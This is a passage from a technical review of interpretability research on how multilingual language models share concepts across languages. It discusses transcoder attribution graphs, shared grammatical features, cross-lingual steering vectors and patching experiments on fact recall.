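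The replacement is far from exact. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for an 18-layer model on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, and the two models had the same most likely token half the time. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add the errors back and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The output then matches the original's exactly, though the two models may still compute it differently.

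For each prompt, they draw an attribution graph, whose arrows show how much one feature contributes to another. Pruning the graph typically removes about 90% of its nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains. The pruned graph is a hypothesis about the original model. They test this hypothesis by changing the features in that model and seeing how its answer changes.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

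Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their transcoder had 30 million features. They prompted the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, ending each prompt with an opening quotation mark. The model completed the prompts with "large", "grand" and the Chinese word for "big".

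In the graphs, the answer appeared to depend on an operation (find the opposite), a word to apply it to (small) and a language. Lindsey and colleagues changed each in turn. They took the replacement features for the operation from an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small", and those for the word from an English prompt asking for the opposite of "hot".

| Change | Position and depth | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
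| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposite → synonym | Last position, middle layers | "little" | "minuscule" | Chinese for "tiny" |
| Small → hot | The word "small", early layers | "cold" | "froid" | Chinese for "cold" |
| Language | Last position, first few layers | Chinese for "big" | "big" | "grand" |

The answer "froid" shows more than the translation experiments did. When a patched model writes the Chinese for BOOK, it only has to express the concept the researchers copied in. Here they copied in HOT from an English prompt, and the model had to compute the opposite before expressing it in French. The features for HOT that came from English therefore work as input to a further step in French.

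The operation can also be separated from the language. The two are hard to tell apart in translation prompts, since "translate into Italian" contains both. Lindsey and colleagues note that their synonym and antonym features can be understood as function vectors, and changing them did not change the language of the answer.

Two of the three swaps used very strong interventions, which is a reason for caution. To change the operation, the researchers pushed the antonym features to −5 times their normal activation, well past switching them off, and added the synonym features at 6 times theirs. The answer changed only at about 4 times. The language swap also used −5 and 6, whereas −0.5 and 1.5 were enough to change the word. Activations this large never occur in ordinary text, so the operation and language swaps are better evidence of what the features can do to the model than of what they do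 in normal use. However, the threshold for changing the operation was similar in all three languages, which would be unlikely if the features were specific to English.

Lindsey and colleagues report each change separately, and they report only three of the six possible language switches. Their prompts were also written in the language of the expected answer, so the features they swapped may represent the language of the surrounding text, which the model then uses for its answer.

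### The step that the graph leaves out

The swaps show that the antonym features and the features for "small" both matter, but the graph does not explain how the model combines them to get "large". The antonym features seem to act by changing where attention heads attend, and the method takes attention patterns as given. It can trace what a head moves from one position to another, but it cannot explain why the head attended where it did. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of counterexample to their approach.

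They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs cover only a small part of the model's mechanisms.

The transcoder may also misrepresent the order of steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a toy network whose true computation is known. Because a feature can write directly to many later layers, the transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same output. The training penalty for having many active features encouraged this replacement. Preliminary evidence suggests similar discrepancies in real language models. This problem does not invalidate the swap results, since Lindsey and colleagues performed the swaps in the original model, but it weakens conclusions drawn from the arrows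 alone.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without a transcoder. It tested six adjectives in each of nine languages, for a total of 54 prompts. It found neurons for the language, mostly in the final layers, and neurons for the word in the early and middle layers, but no single neuron for the antonym relation across all the prompts. The relation may be spread over several neurons, or Llama may handle it differently from Claude. Either way, there is less evidence outside Claude for a shared operation than for a shared word.

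### How much the languages share

In Claude's three antonym graphs, Lindsey and colleagues grouped 27 features under labels they considered multilingual. Of these, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. So a feature can respond to the same meaning in every language and still affect the answer more in one language than in another.

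They looked at three more sets of translated prompts, about the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. Features active in every language made up only 0.8–2.6% of the nodes in each graph, yet 10–58% of the paths to the answer ran through them. In some graphs, then, most of the paths did not include these features.

For a broader measure, the group took paragraphs on many topics, along with their French and Chinese translations. They recorded which features became active anywhere in each version and measured the overlap between languages with the Jaccard index. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle, where it also exceeded the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Translations share names and numbers as well as ideas, so some of the extra overlap may have little to do with abstract meaning.

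The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller 18-layer model, with more than twice the shared proportion according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The difference was most noticeable for Chinese paired with English or French, and small for English paired with French. This suggests that larger models rely less on similar spelling to link languages. But the comparison involves only two models, each with its own transcoder, and part of the difference could come from how well each transcoder picks out shared features.

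### English as the default output

Features shared across languages can still favor one of them. In Claude, the multilingual features for saying "large" often act more strongly on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. French and Chinese depend more on additional features, such as one for saying "large" in French. English quotation-mark features work indirectly, by suppressing features that would suppress the English word and promote the foreign one. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the middle layers are truly multilingual but that English is the default output.

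An ablation experiment in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that features for a word and features for the output language can be removed separately. The model had to translate "love" into Spanish, French or German. Removing a group of features for the output language made the English word the most likely answer in all three cases. Removing the group for the word "love" left fragments such as French "Le" and German "Du", which are in the right language but have lost the meaning. The English answers are not conclusive, because the model could have copied "love" from the prompt.

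If English is the default output, the shared middle layers might exist only because English dominates the training data. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training their own 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the data, and one further model had no English at all. They scored each feature by the entropy of its activity across languages,

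$$H(f) = -\sum_{\ell} p_\ell(f)\,\log p_\ell(f),$$

where $p_\ell(f)$ is the share of the feature's active passages that are in language $\ell$. The score is zero for a feature that is active in one language only, and highest for one that is equally active in all of them.

In every 12-layer model, the average score rose in the middle layers and fell towards the end. The model trained without English followed the same curve, peaking at layers 5 and 6, so multilingual features do not require English as an intermediary. But in the models trained with English, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77% to 84% as English's share of the data grew. These models are small, with about 178 million parameters, and high entropy shows only that a feature is active in every language, not that it has the same function in each.

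Harrasse and colleagues also swapped language features in the last layers. This made the word in the new language much more likely, but making it the model's top prediction usually took further changes or a search for the right strength.

### Why grammar is a harder test

Writers in every language describe lemons, and this shared subject matter may be enough for a model to align the words for LEMON. Grammatical categories have less in common across languages. The word for "moon" is masculine in German and feminine in French, and Turkish has no grammatical gender. Finnish has many more cases than German. Even the plural, which reflects a fact about the world, is marked in different places. French changes the article, noun and verb ("le docteur est" becomes "les docteurs sont"), while Turkish adds suffixes. So a model could learn each language's endings separately and still write all of them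 correctly.

Brinkmann and colleagues looked for shared grammatical features in Llama 3 8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and in Aya 23 8B, whose developers designed it for 23 languages. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took sentences in those 23 languages from a collection in which linguists had labelled each word's number, gender, tense and so on.
2. For each category and language, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the category from the model's hidden states at layer 16.
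3. They estimated how much each sparse autoencoder feature affected the probe's answer, and kept the top 32.
4. They compared these lists across languages.

Step 3 would take one run per feature with ordinary patching. The group used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all features together from the slope of the probe's output $m$:

$$\text{effect of } f_i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\big(f_i^{\text{patch}} - f_i^{\text{clean}}\big).$$

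To make the estimate more accurate, they combined slopes from several points between the two values.

The lists overlapped by up to 50% on the Jaccard index. A 50% overlap between two languages means they share about 21 of the 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender. The two models had similar overlaps despite their different training data.

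To check that the probes depended on shared features, the researchers removed every feature that appeared on at least two languages' lists. In Llama 3, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so the probes relied mostly on a small number of features.

### Flipping tense, number and gender in translation

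A probe can read information that the model never uses, so Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether changing a feature would change the model's output. They chose one feature each for tense, number and gender, and changed one at a time while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. For every new token, they set the feature at the last position to a multiple of its highest normal activation. A successful change to tense would turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense translation in whichever of the four languages the model was writing.

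Each setting used 64 examples. The translations were fed back into the unmodified model, where probes tested whether the property had flipped. Changing one feature was often enough to flip it, though for some categories this often failed. The other properties rarely changed. This selectivity matters because the features for different grammatical properties overlap, by 13.9% on average across all pairs and by 40.6% for singular and masculine.

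The interventions worked less reliably on natural sentences. Some failed or made the model produce nonsense, and the researchers had to tune their strength for each category and language. A feature can therefore be common to French and Turkish without having the same effect in both. Some features with a large effect on the probes had little effect on the model's writing, so recognising the past tense and producing it may depend on partly different features.

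The autoencoders may exaggerate how many features the languages share, because Brinkmann and colleagues trained them on 250 million tokens of mostly English text. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that features learned from English alone represent rarer, language-specific distinctions weakly or not at all. If the autoencoder has no feature for a Turkish plural ending, that information goes into the error term, and researchers can find only the shared plural feature. The successful flips show that shared features exist and affect the output, but the overlap of up to 50% may overestimate how much grammar the languages share.

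*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) extends this work to more complex grammar, covering number agreement, pronoun gender, and sentences such as "I know what she saw", where "what" stands for the missing object of "saw". Its seven languages are English, French, German, Dutch, Italian, Russian and Bulgarian. It includes a control with random labels, to which a specific intervention should not transfer. In one comparison, interventions that drew on any of the languages differed little from those limited to one language family, with significant differences only at the first noun phrase. This is consistent with grammatical mechanisms shared beyond closely related languages, but all seven languages are Indo-European, so the comparison provides little evidence about languages as different as Turkish and Chinese.

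## Steering in English to change text in other languages

Making a steering vector requires only a model's hidden states for two contrasting sets of texts, whereas the feature interventions relied on a second network to supply the directions. If a vector made from English texts changes what the model writes about in French, the model's computation in French must also be sensitive to that direction. Some researchers also compare vectors made from different languages, because they think the language whose vectors work best shows whether the model's concepts are language-neutral or closer to English.

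### A vector for "animal"

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, built steering vectors for 72 words in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. For each word in each language, they used ten sentences on its topic, such as "The zoo has a wide variety of animal species", and ten prompts that the word could complete. GPT-4o wrote these texts and native speakers corrected them.

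The English vector for ANIMAL at layer $j$ is the difference between two averages:

$$v^{(j)} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} h^{(j)}(s_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h^{(j)}(r_i),$$

where the $s_i$ are the animal sentences and the $r_i$ are $m$ contrasting ones. Some words have an obvious contrast, such as "good" and "bad". For the rest, a general set of sentences serves as the contrast. Averaging weakens whatever is peculiar to one sentence, such as the zoo, and subtraction removes what the two sets have in common.

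The model then continues the French prompt "Il a vu un" ("He saw a"), which almost any noun could follow. As it does, the researchers add $\gamma\, v^{(j)}$ to its hidden states at layer $j$, where $\gamma$ is the steering strength.

A steering strength of 5 worked best on five words set aside for tuning. A run counted as a success if the text contained the target word and did not become incoherent or repetitive.

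For this prompt, the target words are "animal" and "animaux". "Animal" is spelled the same in English, so it could be an English word in a French sentence. About 15 of the words look the same in English and French, and 14 in English and Dutch. The German prompts for ANIMAL are a clearer test, because the model has to write a word such as "Tier" or "Haustier".

Subtraction should also remove the language of the sentences. If each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, then

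$$(z_{\text{ANIMAL}} + z_{\text{English}}) - (z_{\text{other}} + z_{\text{English}}) = z_{\text{ANIMAL}} - z_{\text{other}},$$

and French sentences would give the same vector. Schut and colleagues found that vectors for the same topic in different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Ten sentences give a noisy average, which would lower the similarity even if the true directions were identical. But adding a vector for the language brought the topic vectors closer together, so part of the difference does depend on language.

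### "Good" and "bad" in Spanish and Chinese text

Wu and colleagues had earlier built vectors from single words. They subtracted the hidden states for "Bad" from those for "Good" at layer 17 of Llama 3 8B, multiplied the result by 5, and added it in the same layer at the beginning of a Spanish or Chinese text. For comparison, they did the same with "Bueno" and "Malo" in Spanish and 好 and 坏 in Chinese. To make the text more negative, they reversed the vector.

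The model continued 1,000 openings in each language, and the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. Other models scored each continuation's sentiment, relevance to the opening, and perplexity. Perplexity is higher when a text is less predictable and therefore probably less fluent. The prompts stated that all the text would be in Spanish or Chinese, because Llama tended to switch back to English.

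English words changed the sentiment about as well as words in the language of the text. The cost in fluency was mostly small:

| Text and direction | Perplexity without steering | With words in the text's language | With English words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish, more negative | 7.35 | 10.54 | 8.75 |
| Spanish, more positive | 7.35 | 7.98 | 7.35 |
| Chinese, more negative | 11.06 | 10.78 | 11.36 |
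| Chinese, more positive | 11.06 | 11.12 | 10.90 |

The standard deviation across seeds was between 1 and 3, so only the increase from 7.35 to 10.54 stands out. Relevance hardly changed.

In Llama 2, English words sometimes worked better than words in the language of the text. Without steering, the Spanish continuations had an average sentiment score of 0.144. Steering towards negative sentiment with Spanish words left it at 0.143, while English words lowered it to 0.097. Steering Chinese text towards positive sentiment with Chinese words raised the average perplexity to 546, compared with 14 for English words. The standard deviation with Chinese words was 1,544, which suggests that one or two of the ten runs had very high perplexity and the rest were normal.

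Because there is only one pair of words per language, these differences may reflect the words more than the languages. "Bueno" often opens a Spanish sentence in the sense of "well", and 好 can also mean "very". A vector made from either word may contain less sentiment than one made from "Good".

Wu and colleagues also used English words to steer arithmetic and Python code. For sums such as "4=1+3", they added the difference between the states for "three" and "two" at layer 25 of Llama 3 and layer 30 of Llama 2. At the best steering strengths, the models wrote 2 instead of 3 and then added "+1" to correct the sum in over 90% of cases. For Python code, they used the words "start" and "end" to steer Llama 2 at layer 17, which changed up to 67% of `range(end)` calls to `range(0, end)`.

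The code result helps to rule out a simpler explanation for steering between languages. If a model's output vectors for "good" and "bueno" are similar, an English steering vector could promote the Spanish word directly, without any shared processing. There is little reason to expect the output vectors for the word "start" and the digit 0 to be similar.

### English vectors compared with vectors from the output language

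Schut and colleagues wanted to know whether models choose their topic words in English and translate them later. They applied the logit lens to 720 generated sentences per model and found that nouns and verbs often appeared in English in earlier layers, while articles and prepositions rarely did in Llama 3.1 70B and Aya 23 35B. In Mandarin text, the share of words that appeared first in English ranged from 41% in Aya, which trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma 2 27B, which trained mainly on English.

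They then ran the steering experiment on these three models and on Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral. Each prompt was in the intended output language, and they combined the topic vector with a language vector. For Dutch, the language vector was the average state for Dutch sentences minus the average for English ones, and they added it with a strength of 10. They tried the topic vector at every fifth layer and the language vector at every second layer, and reported the results for the best layers.

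English topic vectors generally had a higher success rate than vectors from any other language, including the output language. English sentences about animals were therefore more effective than Dutch ones at making a model write about animals in Dutch. English vectors were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer. On average, steering worked at 20–40% of the layers.

*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) also computes language vectors by subtracting English states from states in another language. It adds these vectors when a model has to learn a task from examples in one language and perform it in another. This improved accuracy across three models and 19 languages, and the vectors also worked for related languages.

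### Blending a fact in two languages

Schut and colleagues tested whether facts have a common representation by mixing hidden states from two prompts. One asks for the capital of Canada in English and the other asks for it in Dutch. If each state is the sum of a fact and a language, then a mixture with weight $\alpha$ on Dutch is

$$\alpha\,h_{\text{Dutch prompt}} + (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{English prompt}} = z_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha\, z_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{English}}.$$

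Changing $\alpha$ should change the language of the answer but not the fact it states. Accuracy did generally stay between its levels in the two languages. All four models were most likely to answer in English.

This is weaker evidence for a common representation than it seems, because "Ottawa" is the right answer in both languages. If each state already makes that word likely, a mixture of them probably will too, even if they represent the fact in unrelated ways. The results for English and Mandarin are more informative because the names differ. The preference for English answers is also hard to interpret, because it could come from later layers defaulting to English rather than from how the model represents the fact.

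### Could English vectors work best in a neutral space?

Schut and colleagues conclude from the steering results that the concept space is centred on English. Their argument has two premises:

1. If the space were neutral, vectors from every language would work about equally well.
2. English vectors work best.

The first premise assumes that researchers can estimate a concept's direction equally well from every language. Suppose that ANIMAL has one neutral direction $c$, and that the vector from language $\ell$ is

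$$v_\ell = s_\ell\, c + e_\ell,$$

where $s_\ell$ is the amount of the concept that the vector captures and $e_\ell$ is everything else. Let the English vector be $(4, 1)$ and the German one $(2, 1)$, with the concept as the first coordinate. At a strength of 5, the English vector pushes the state by 20 along the concept and the German one by only 10. If the model needs a push of 15 before it writes about animals, only the English vector succeeds, although the concept is the same in both languages. At a strength of 7.5, the German vector would also provide the required push, but its unwanted part would grow from 5 to 7.5 and make the text more likely to collapse.

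The vectors in this experiment probably differed in quality. All four models had seen a lot of English, and three of them had little or no training focused on Dutch or Mandarin. Rare words on the list, such as "serendipity" and "gobbledygook", could make the difference larger, since Körner and colleagues' patching results suggest that models align rare concepts poorly across languages.

The translations also introduce noise. For LAND, the English texts use only "land", but the French ones use several words, including "terrain", "campagne" (countryside) and "atterrir" (to land an aircraft). The French words for SEA include "zoo", presumably by mistake. A vector averaged over such sentences would represent a single concept less clearly.

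Tokenization favours English too. In Llama 3.1 70B, the words averaged 1.39 tokens in English, 1.80 in Mandarin and between 2.03 and 2.12 in the other three languages. In Mixtral, the Mandarin words averaged 3.52 tokens, and none was a single token. A model has to assemble the meaning of a split word over several positions, so an average over the sentence may capture less of it. However, the difficulty of writing a split word cannot explain the result, because the English and Dutch vectors had the same Dutch target words.

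The choice of strength may also have mattered, because Schut and colleagues used one strength for topic vectors from all languages, so a language with shorter vectors got weaker steering. The language vector could also have helped the English topic vectors in particular. Since it subtracts English, it would cancel any trace of English left in a topic vector, but not a trace of French or German.

An English-centred space does not clearly predict this result either. If the model fully converted French sentences about animals into English representations by the middle layers, French and English vectors from those layers would be the same and would work equally well. English vectors would work better only if that conversion were imperfect. But a neutral space would produce the same result if the model converted French into it less accurately than English. The success rates may therefore measure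 how well the model maps each language into its shared space, rather than which language that space resembles.

### Vectors of equal length

In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) removed one of these differences by scaling all vectors to the same length. They made separate vectors for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm by contrasting figurative sentences with plain image captions in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. The model then continued a caption in one of the languages, and another model judged whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech.

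Across 408 combinations of model, languages and figure of speech, steering with a vector from another language raised the average rate from 12.1% to 20.4%. The gain was largest for metaphor, at 17.2 percentage points, and smallest for sarcasm, at 1.0. English was not the best source of vectors. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, from using each language's vectors to steer text in the other five. It excludes sarcasm, which had no Spanish or German data.

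| Language of the vector | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 7.2 | 9.4 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Chinese | 14.8 | 15.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| Bengali | 22.6 | 17.1 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| Spanish | 9.5 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Italian | 16.5 | 17.1 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| German | 6.7 | 10.6 | 3.0 | 5.9 |

The comparison favors Bengali vectors because they were not used to steer Bengali text, which hardly responded in three of the models. But this explains only part of the gap. In Qwen3-8B, leaving out Bengali text would raise the average for English vectors from 7.2 to about 9, if they steered Bengali text as poorly as the average vector did.

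These results are evidence against a general rule that English vectors work best, but they do not suggest that Bengali is the models' internal language. Bengali was the best source of vectors in Qwen3-8B even though that model rarely wrote figurative Bengali, with or without steering. A language can therefore provide a good vector even if the model does not write it well.

The vectors may contain more than the figure of speech. The figurative examples came from sources such as tweets, while the plain ones were captions, so a vector could also push the text away from the style of a caption. The vectors still produced gains when Liu and colleagues took the plain sentences from the figurative datasets instead. But vectors for the wrong figures of speech also raised the rate in a test on English and Chinese, so the effect was not entirely specific. Figurative style may also behave differently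 from a concept such as ANIMAL.

For each output language, Liu and colleagues also averaged the vectors from all the other languages. They compared this average with the language's own vector and with what remained of that vector after they removed the part along the average:

$$r = v_{\text{own}} - (v_{\text{own}} \cdot \bar{v})\,\bar{v},$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average, scaled to length 1. They then scaled $r$ to the same length too. The average did at least as well as the language's own vector in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language, while the remainder did worse than the language's own vector in all 24. Most of the useful direction therefore seems to be common to several languages. The remainder still had some effect, since it beat unsteered text in 52 of 88 more detailed comparisons.

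The results for English text are the most relevant to Schut and colleagues' argument. In all four models, the average of the other five languages' vectors produced more figurative English than the English vector did (29.8% versus 21.9% in Qwen3-8B). English examples were therefore neither necessary nor the best choice, even for steering English text.

### How pooling languages changes the result

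Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, compared an English sentiment vector with one from 11 languages together. They made both from lists of positive and negative words, and counted a continuation as successful if it had the right sentiment and was in the right language. These are some of the success rates:

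| Model and text | English vector | Pooled vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, English | 95.0% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 3, Japanese | 80.2% | 76.8% |
| Gemma 3, Icelandic | 62.3% | 66.8% |
| Gemma 3, Basque | 54.7% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3, Hausa | 54.6% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3, Chinese | 53.4% | 48.0% |

Pooling helped mostly in languages with less training data, though not in every model. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop for Chinese to Qwen's specialisation in that language. This explanation is incomplete, because the vector that outperformed the pooled one was English, not Chinese. They did not test vectors made only from the output language, so their results do not show whether the English vector would have outperformed those.

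Laurent and colleagues' results show that the length of a vector matters. At the highest strength, the English vector often made Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 produce incoherent text, while the pooled vector was generally more stable. Laurent and colleagues suggest that the pooled vector is shorter because it is averaged over languages. Even the pooled vector can be too long for some languages. In Gemma 3, its length was about 5,000, compared with about 2,000 for typical Javanese states. A strength that suits English text may therefore be too high for Javanese, whatever the vector's direction.

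The word lists are machine translations of an English list and keep the English ratings, so they are not independent samples of how each language expresses sentiment. Pooling them can average out noise in the model's states, but it cannot remove an English bias about which words count as positive.

### English-only tools and the choice of layer

*Multilingual Steering by Design* provides evidence that the data used to derive a steering vector affects steering even when the model stays the same. It compares sparse autoencoders trained on English Wikipedia with ones trained on the same amount of text from 21 languages. The vectors change the output language rather than the topic. In one test, the prompt asks for a translation into German, and the vector pushes the model to write it in another language.

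In Gemma 2 9B, the multilingual autoencoders gave better control of the output language and better translations and summaries. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were smaller and mainly in quality. Each comparison used one model, so the differences between autoencoders cannot come from the model's concept space. They show that data from a single language can produce worse directions for other languages, which is a reason not to treat a vector's success as a direct measure of the space it came from.

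The study also proposes a rule for choosing the layer before any steering. At each layer, it computes the correlations between the vectors for the 21 languages and finds the share of the variation that lies along one main direction:

$$f = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\sum_k \lambda_k},$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. It treats $f$ as a measure of what the languages share and $1-f$ as a measure of how separable they are, and selects layers where the two are about equal. This gave layers 13–15 in Llama and layers 14 and 23 in Gemma, which were also among the best layers in the steering tests.

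The rule seems useful, but the interpretation of $f$ is doubtful. Each language's vector is its average state minus the average for the other languages. If each language has the same amount of data, the 21 vectors add up to zero, so they cannot all point the same way. A high $f$ could mean that the languages separate mostly along one axis, such as script, rather than that they share a representation of meaning.

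The best layer also depended on the task. In Llama, steering towards the language the prompt already asked for worked steadily better at deeper layers, while steering towards a different language worked best near layers 13–15. Vectors from different source languages might also work best at different layers, so comparing them at a few fixed layers could favour one language by accident.

### Shared concepts need not be neutral

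The mean-patch experiments cannot settle this dispute because, although Körner and colleagues' average worked without any English input, an average of English-like states would have worked too.

Models with more balanced training data provide stronger evidence that languages can share representations without relying on English. In BLOOM, which had no clear middle language, the tokens nearest to the intermediate states were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. Yet Wu and colleagues found that English and Chinese translations of each other had more similar states than unrelated sentences did, especially in the middle layers. Harrasse and colleagues' small model trained without English also developed multilingual features. English may still shape the shared representations in Llama or Gemma.

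In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for shared neurons instead of shared directions. They identified neurons that are consistently active for particular languages, and separated those shared by several languages from those exclusive to one. Switching off a small core of shared parameters severely damaged performance in every language. As models developed over time, shared neurons became more common and more important, while exclusive ones became less important.

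Chen and colleagues describe this core as independent of any language. Their experiment supports the claim that all the languages depend on it, but a component that converted every language into English would also be active for many languages, and switching it off would damage the model's performance in all of them. Their results are better evidence against separate processing for each language than against a shared space that leans towards English.

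Other 2026 experiments confirm that directions derived from English work in other languages, but don't settle how language-neutral those directions are. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), vectors for "antonym" taken from English prompts led a model to write Spanish rather than English antonyms in a Spanish context. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) steers models that answer questions about images. Directions estimated with an English prompt changed the reported colour in 83.5% of cases for English questions and 83.0% for Chinese ones. For people's names, the rate fell from 43.8% in English to 11.7% in Chinese, so some of the information in the English directions is much harder to use in Chinese.

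Transfer also works from Chinese to English, but the effect can be too weak to change the text. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) studies models that send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Forcing an English text through the experts associated with Chinese words for money raised the probability of English money words 3.6 times as much as randomly chosen experts did, but the generated text hardly changed. This is successful transfer if judged by probabilities alone, but a failure by Schut and colleagues' criterion.

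A stronger test of the English-centred view would repeat the experiment in Baichuan-2, whose middle layers lean towards Chinese, and in BLOOM. The vectors for each language would need to have the same length and be made from equally clean sentences, with strength and layer tuned separately for each language. If the dominant language determines which vectors work best, Chinese vectors should work best in Baichuan-2, and no language should have a clear lead in BLOOM. If English vectors still worked best in both models, the cause would more likely be the words and sentences used to make the vectors.

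## Why the order depends on the task

Dumas and colleagues found that when Llama 2 translates a word, patches at the last position change the output language before they change the concept. For questions of fact, *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* reports that content reaches the last position before the language does. "Content" means different things in the two studies, so the results conflict much less than they seem to, although Dumas and colleagues describe them as opposite.

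### Three pairs of questions about countries

A fact such as "The capital of France is Paris" has a subject (France), a relation ("capital of") and an answer (Paris). The fact-recall researchers tested three models: Meta's XGLM (7.5 billion parameters, 32 layers), a 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM (42 layers) and Google's mT5-xl (3.7 billion parameters), which has a different architecture. They used only facts that the model completed correctly. They copied the last-position state from an English prompt into another prompt, one layer at a time, and chose each pair of prompts to have one thing in common.

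In one set-up, both prompts are in the same language. The source prompt is "The capital of France is" and the receiving prompt is "The language spoken in Germany is". If the model answers "Berlin", the copied state supplied the relation and the receiving prompt supplied the subject. If it answers "Paris", the copied state already contained the answer.

To find out when the state starts to carry the output language, the researchers kept the relation the same and changed the language. They patched from "France's capital is" into the Spanish for "The capital of Germany is", which the model normally completes with "Berlín". The English spelling "Berlin" would show that the patched state carried the output language but not yet the answer, and "París" would show the reverse. They didn't count mixed answers that are spelled the same in both languages.

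The last set-up keeps the same subject and tests whether the relation and the language arrive separately. The source prompt again asks for France's capital in English, while the receiving prompt asks in Spanish for France's official language, which would normally produce "francés". "París" would combine the source prompt's relation with Spanish, and "French" would combine the receiving prompt's relation with English.

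Suppose that the relation arrives at layer $r$, the output language at layer $\ell$ and the answer at layer $o$, with $r < \ell < o$. The three set-ups should then produce these answers:

| Layer of the patch | Same language | Same relation | Same subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before $r$ | German | Berlín | francés |
| From $r$ to $\ell$ | Berlin | Berlín | París |
| From $\ell$ to $o$ | Berlin | Berlin | Paris |
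| From $o$ onwards | Paris | Paris | Paris |

"París" in the last column is ambiguous on its own, because the state might hold PARIS as a concept that has no language yet. The pairs with the same relation provide a check, because the output there would also be "París" if the state held that concept, but not if it held only the relation.

### Relation, then language, then answer

XGLM and EuroLLM followed the predicted pattern. Both are decoder-only models, so, like Llama, they process the prompt and the answer in a single stack of layers. The table gives the percentage of prompt pairs for which a patch produced each mixed answer, labelled with the examples above.

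| Model and receiving language | Same relation: "Berlin" | Same relation: "París" | Same subject: "París" | Same subject: "French" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EuroLLM, Korean | 75.7 | 0.1 | 71.4 | 5.1 |
| EuroLLM, Russian | 63.5 | 4.6 | 61.7 | 9.3 |
| EuroLLM, Spanish | 34.2 | 5.0 | 41.7 | 2.8 |
| EuroLLM, Vietnamese | 16.1 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| XGLM, Russian | 51.4 | 2.2 | 64.8 | 4.1 |
| XGLM, Korean | 47.1 | 0.3 | 41.3 | 21.7 |
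| mT5, Russian | 36.1 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| mT5, Korean | 32.3 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 12.1 |

The clearest result is that the output language almost always came before the answer when both prompts used the same relation. The source prompt's answer appeared in the receiving prompt's language no more than 8.7% of the time in any model or language. The evidence that the relation comes before the language is strong in some languages but less consistent. It rests on fewer pairs (98 for Korean in EuroLLM and 46 in XGLM), and the results for Vietnamese, which EuroLLM was not trained on, weakly suggest the opposite order.

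The probability of the normal answer supports the same order. When the prompts had the same relation, patching the middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM left this probability almost unchanged or raised it. So for some languages, the model retrieved the fact better with the relation from the English prompt than with the one it built from the prompt's own language. When the relations differed, the probability generally fell at much earlier layers.

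Every source prompt was in English, so the model may have answered "Berlin" by defaulting to English rather than by following a transferred instruction. The same doubt applies to the function-vector patches. Qian and Scherrer found such a default in three other models. Patching from French into Korean would distinguish the two explanations. A default to English cannot explain "París" in the pairs with the same subject, because there the model kept to Spanish.

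### Why mT5 shows no separate stages

In mT5, patches between prompts with the same subject rarely produced either mixed answer. The relation became transferable at layers 15–21 and the language at layers 15–19, so the state holds one without the other at almost no layers.

The fact-recall researchers suggest that the architecture is responsible. In mT5, one stack of layers, the encoder, reads the whole prompt, and a second, the decoder, writes the answer. Every decoder layer can use the encoder's final output, so the relation and the language are both available from the first decoder layer and don't have to be retrieved at different times. In a decoder-only model, the last position at layer 10 can use only what the other positions have computed by then. It may therefore pick up the relation as soon as that is ready and the language a few layers later.

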